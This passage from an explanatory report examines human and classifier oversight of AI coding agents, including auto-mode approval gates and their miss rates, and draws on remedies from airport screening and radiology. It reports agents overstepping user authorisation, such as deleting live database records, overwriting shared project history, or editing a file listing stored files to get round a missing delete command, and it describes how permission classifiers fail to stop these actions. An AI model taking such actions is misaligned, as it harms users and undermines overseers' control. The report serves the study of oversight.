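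Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use during May and June 2026. It studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

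Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 sessions end in serious harm in either mode, and that the systems flag all 20. If they flag a total of 317 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 833 per 10,000 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems often flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something dangerous, which would increase the total without adding any harm. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

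The users also differed. People had to choose auto mode because it was not yet the default, and those who kept manual approval may have worked more often on live systems, where serious harm is possible. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, because agents in auto mode work longer without stopping and so have more opportunities to do harm in each session. The result fits the claim that auto mode is safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

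### What the classifier misses

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

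Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter, but it accepted more missed dangerous actions to avoid interrupting the work. The quick yes-or-no judgement by itself missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the longer reasoning raised the miss rate to 17% but cut false alarms to 0.4%, or from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic made this choice even though a false alarm is less disruptive here than a hard stop is in a hospital. The agent can usually try another approach straight away.

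In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For instance, a developer might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes. The agent then tries to overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier treats the vague request as permission.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job in a system that also contains similar jobs the user has no authority over. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted.

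The tiers caused many of those failures. In 51 cases the unsafe action was an edit within the project, which the classifier never checks. For example, when the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. Anthropic had put project edits in a low tier because developers can undo them, but an edit is harder to undo if the file controls a live system. An organisation that sorts actions by the tool an agent uses, rather than by their effects, can easily put a severe action in the wrong tier.

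The classifier allowed 70% of the 91 unsafe actions that it did check. Auto mode was somewhat stricter when the stakes were higher. It allowed 75% of unsafe actions in high-impact settings, compared with 88% in low-impact ones, but it also blocked 35% of safe actions in high-impact settings, compared with 9% in low-impact ones.

Ji and colleagues warn that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests on the boundary of what the user had authorised. Anthropic has also since given the classifier more information. But their test does suggest that human approvers may have an advantage, because a developer who asks an agent to cancel a job knows which job they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. The experiment with 1,053 testers could not measure this advantage properly, because they were not working on their own projects and the planted commands were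 clearly dangerous rather than ambiguous.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Independent surveys also suggest that approvers often don't look closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely to do this than the rest (61% versus 67%).

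In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. When asked how they handled them, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not like to admit to carelessness, so the true figures could be worse.

Developers seem to try to check more dangerous requests more carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

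But developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It may still have another cause, but it gives little support to the EU AI Act's reliance on awareness in Article 14.

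### Should people still review the riskiest changes?

Like Singapore's guidance on agents, Anthropic still wants people involved when the stakes are high. It recommends that they review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on).

Some of Anthropic's customers already match oversight to risk, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article. Their examples show that some people work this way, but not that they catch more errors.

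Leaving auto mode replaces the classifier with approval prompts. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, this would reduce the catch rate from 89% to 13.6% for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. To match the classifier, a developer would need a catch rate more than six times that of the testers. That is possible for someone who knows the system and expects danger, but it would be safer to keep the classifier running and add human approval. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does something similar by setting auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

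The advice makes most sense if people pay much more attention to a rare request clearly marked as dangerous than to the hundredth routine prompt. This is plausible. None of the studies described here tests it directly, but two come close.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

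| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Share of the seven excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed eight actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model removed only harmless actions, so the share of prompts with excessive actions rose from 39% to 70%. People in that group blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If fewer prompts and a higher share of excessive actions were enough to restore attention, they should have blocked more.

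The people who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, though it probably felt cautious. These participants felt about as much in control as the others.

Yan's prompts looked the same in all three groups, and people weren't told when a model had flagged a request as suspicious. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making prompts rarer, but not of making them clearer. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, and some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

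In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that made a check fail. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed that something was wrong when a check failed.

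However, a failed check is strong evidence of an error, while a "high-stakes" label means only that an error would matter. Leuven's doctors overrode most of their top-tier alerts, but German radiologists often changed their minds when an alert pointed to a particular suspicious spot. If developers respond the same way, a prompt that explains what looks wrong with a command should work better than one that says only that the command affects a live system.

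Codex shows how rare such prompts could be. Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. With the reviewing agent, only three did. A developer could spend ten minutes on each of three requests, but not on each of 720. But the developer never sees the 713 requests that the reviewing agent approved, and so can't catch any mistakes among them.

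Nobody yet knows how many requests are best. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, and finds that more requests improve oversight up to a point and then make it worse. The paper proposes an experiment with real reviewers as the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that human involvement is often most valuable at important decisions and when something unusual happens, but that the evidence does not establish where to set the threshold.

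Researchers could test approval tiers directly by randomly assigning developers to approve either every command or only a few, with an explanation of what each of those few would do and why it looked dangerous. After several weeks of ordinary work, they could plant the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command in both groups and compare how often developers caught it. Anthropic could also look for evidence in its existing records. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent sometimes asks the developer for permission to go ahead. These requests are already rare and have a reason behind them, so the share of dangerous ones that developers refuse would show whether people check carefully when it matters most. The August announcement does not report that share.

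## What keeps overseers attentive?

Neither severity labels nor fewer interruptions reliably make people check more carefully. Other remedies change what overseers see, when they see it, how long they work, or who else checks the same case.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners look for weapons in bags that almost never contain any. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the fake item removed from the image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that regulations in many countries require TIP, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

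Planting threats makes them less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested this in the laboratory by adding known targets to searches for rare ones and giving feedback after the known targets. People missed fewer of the rare targets, apparently because they had come to expect targets more often. The planted targets also seemed to guide attention towards features they shared with real ones. An insurer that planted misspelt names might therefore make its reviewers better at finding misspelt names but no better at finding wrong payouts.

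Other remedies have done worse in this kind of search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people answer more slowly. Only adding short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In the expected-value model, more false alarms raise *w*, the share of correct decisions a reviewer overturns.

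*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Threat image projection (TIP) added a fake threat to 2.9% of bag images. Screeners' average detection rate for these threats rose to roughly 90%. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise the fakes, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. The study had no comparison group without TIP, so it can't show how much TIP improved detection.

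The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these covert tests. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of finding it, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners would catch.

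### Measuring a catch rate

An organisation can plant errors among an AI system's decisions in the same way, and the result may change which tier a task belongs in. Take the insurer whose software settles 100,000 claims a year and gets 100 wrong, with a person approving each decision. In one month, the insurer plants 40 errors among about 8,300 claims, and its reviewers catch 22. The catch rate is 22/40, or 55%, and the approximate 95% interval is:

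0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.55 ± 0.15

The true rate is therefore probably between 40% and 70%.

Review was worth its cost in the earlier example if the catch rate was above 25%. The whole interval is above that, so the insurer should keep its reviewers. But suppose the insurer had decided to use the software only if no more than 20 errors a year got through. That requires an 80% catch rate, which is above the whole interval. At 55%, 45 errors would get through, so the insurer should move the task out of the tier that relies on one person's approval. For example, staff could settle large claims themselves and leave the software only those where an error does little harm. To be confident of meeting the 80% requirement, the insurer would need its reviewers to catch about 37 of the 40.

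If reviewers instead caught only four of the 40, the interval would be about 4% to 23%, entirely below the break-even point. The insurer might then do better to remove the approvers and spend the money on software checks and audits, but it would first have to recalculate the break-even point for reviewers who skim.

The 55% may be too optimistic. The month's claims would contain only about eight real errors, so the planted ones would outnumber them five to one. Reviewers would see an error in about one case in 170, rather than one in 1,000, so they would probably be more alert than usual.

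Forty planted errors are also too few to judge individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues estimated how many planted threats each screener had to see before differences in scores mostly reflected differences in ability. The average was 125 for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, and 481 for 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for the person. Screeners saw an average of 345 in six months.

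The insurer should also measure how often reviewers reject correct decisions. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. In the standard signal detection model they use, a reviewer who catches 55% of errors and rejects 5% of correct decisions could catch 82% of errors with no more skill, by becoming suspicious enough to reject 20% of correct decisions. They also warn that planted errors only measure how well reviewers detect the types of error someone thought to plant.

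Asking reviewers how well they are doing is not a good substitute, because people can be confident while missing errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some participants ran generic checks that didn't reveal a hidden defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

### Problems with planting errors

Planted errors can distort what people expect. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through threat image projection (TIP) may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has not added a fake. Covert tests with real objects make this less likely. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. People who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding real threats.

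A planted error can also do real harm if nobody catches it. In the insurer's test, reviewers missed 18 of the 40 planted errors, so the insurer would need software that automatically withdrew those decisions before they took effect. TIP avoids this problem because the weapon exists only on the screen, as did the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in its live prescribing system would take a bigger risk, because a fault in the withdrawal software could endanger a patient.

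In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting errors but acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, which gives the screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

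### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who has to record an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend this sequence, citing an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance.

The British breast-screening study gives a rough idea of how much it could help to decide before seeing the AI's prompts. If readers first examined each image without prompts and kept everything they found, their detection rate for cancers the AI missed might rise from 39% back to 71%. They couldn't expect to do much better, because deciding first protects a person's own judgement without improving it.

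If overseers must form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, they do the whole task themselves, so the organisation saves little labour. Useful advice may also have less effect. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

Late advice can still work when it is easy to check. In Germany's PRAIM study, the software's "safety net" marked suspicious areas only after radiologists had read the mammogram. The radiologists then changed their assessments of some women, 204 of whom were later diagnosed with cancer. They only had to look at a marked spot, whereas a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may need to rethink the whole case.

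### Explanations

An explanation lets the overseer check the reasoning behind an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues presented GPT-4's advice in three formats, which differed in how well they let people check the reasoning and how convincing they made wrong answers. The ranges below depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| | Answer without reasoning | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
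|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first answer was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's answer when it was correct | 81%–90% | 75%–88% | 91%–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong | 25%–31% | 63%–80% | 30% |

Radiologists were most accurate overall with step-by-step reasoning, and its advantage over no AI was statistically clear (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors recognise and correct the model's mistakes, which is true compared with the ranked list but not with an answer alone. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 gave its reasoning as when it gave only an answer. They did better with the reasoning mainly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format and they accepted more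 of its correct answers.

Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. This comparison has less data because it excludes cases where the format affected GPT-4's answer. A hospital could still reasonably choose step-by-step explanations to improve diagnoses, but it should not assume that they raise the catch rate.

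*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for AI agents. People missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is valuable, but the extra confidence could make people less willing to check again. Gaube and colleagues also cite a staff selection experiment in which explanations did not reduce the damage from wrong AI advice.

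### Varying or displaying reliability

The 1993 flight simulations suggest that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies. The highly reliable version missed two malfunctions in 16, and if people caught a third of those, about 1.3 got through. The alternating version missed an average of 4.5, but people caught about four fifths, so only 0.9 got through. (The "third" is an average over two versions, so this is a rough comparison.)

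Even so, an organisation would find it hard to justify deliberately making a live system worse, because people would have to catch several times as many real failures and any lapse would do harm. Planting errors is a safer way to make a system seem less reliable than it is.

Showing people a system's true reliability should help those who overestimate it, though this made only a slight difference in Schuler's experiments. It may also lead a sensible reviewer to check less if 99.9% of decisions are correct. A rating for each case is more useful because it shows people where to look, but the low-rated cases may then get less attention, as may have happened with the images labelled normal in PRAIM.

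### Rotation, limits and practice

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of threat image projection (TIP) data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. If that finding is right, a fixed 20-minute limit may be too long for a busy checkpoint and unnecessarily short for a quiet one.

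The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study rotated among four positions, so they could do other work between turns at the X-ray machine. A company whose reviewers have no other duties would have to pay for breaks or hire more people. Limiting the volume of reviews also can't help people who weren't checking carefully from the start, such as the testers in Anthropic's experiment who approved dangerous commands early in a session.

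Overseers can also rotate between working with AI and working without it, which keeps their skills in use. Regulators require regular practice in some jobs. According to Gan and Gan, US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. In one study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience.

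Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show why an organisation might neglect practice. In their example, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it lets its staff's skills fade and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation detects 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker fails, because its staff have stayed in practice. These figures are illustrative and don't come from real organisations.

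### A second reviewer

Two people who check independently should miss only the errors that both would have missed alone. In the German study that compared single radiologists with pairs, a second reader raised the share of cancers found from 76.5% to 91.3%. If the readers' mistakes had been completely independent, the share would have reached about 94.5%, so the pairs achieved most of the theoretical gain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A second reader may therefore be at least as good as planted errors, though much more expensive.

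A second reviewer helps less if each relies on the other. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Two independent reviewers would catch 84%. If each caught only 40% because they knew about the other, together they would catch 64%, barely more than one reviewer working alone, for twice the labor. If each caught less than 37%, the two would catch fewer errors than one working alone.

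Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of AI in hiring and saw a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two designated overseers, but they did not measure the effect on detection. Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people work together on a search did not help them find rare targets. Working together differs from checking independently, because one person can leave the searching to the other.

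How an organisation arranges the second review also matters. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 20 errors and the first reviewer catches 12. If the second reviewer sees only the remaining 988, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the first reviewer has already approved every decision. Giving both reviewers all 1,000 decisions, and hiding each reviewer's answers from the other, avoids both problems. The organisation can then plant the same errors for both and measure how many they catch between them.

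### Using several remedies together

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that no single remedy is enough. They suggest, for example, giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a different task or more training. They would also separate the job of overseeing an agent from the work that benefits from approving it, and stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible. One of their own ideas is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Breaks and planted errors have an advantage over warnings to be careful because they don't depend on tired people noticing that their judgement has declined. However, they did not test this combination in the paper.

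Gaube and colleagues' framework is also untested. An organisation would use it to check whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to act, and whether the action would work in the circumstances. The researchers applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It could help an organisation work out why reviewers miss planted errors. For instance, more breaks would not help reviewers who missed an error because the relevant test result was on another system.

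Motivation may also need attention. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities, more insight into how the AI worked, and contact with other overseers. The workshops produced ideas for better oversight but did not test whether any of them helped overseers catch more errors.

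Many of these remedies slow people down, so people look for ways around them. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense when asked to explain their overrides, and many Claude Code users turned off its prompts. If an organisation makes reviewers record their own answer first, they could easily enter the same guess every time. The organisation should therefore keep planting errors after adding this step, and count how many decisions bypass review.
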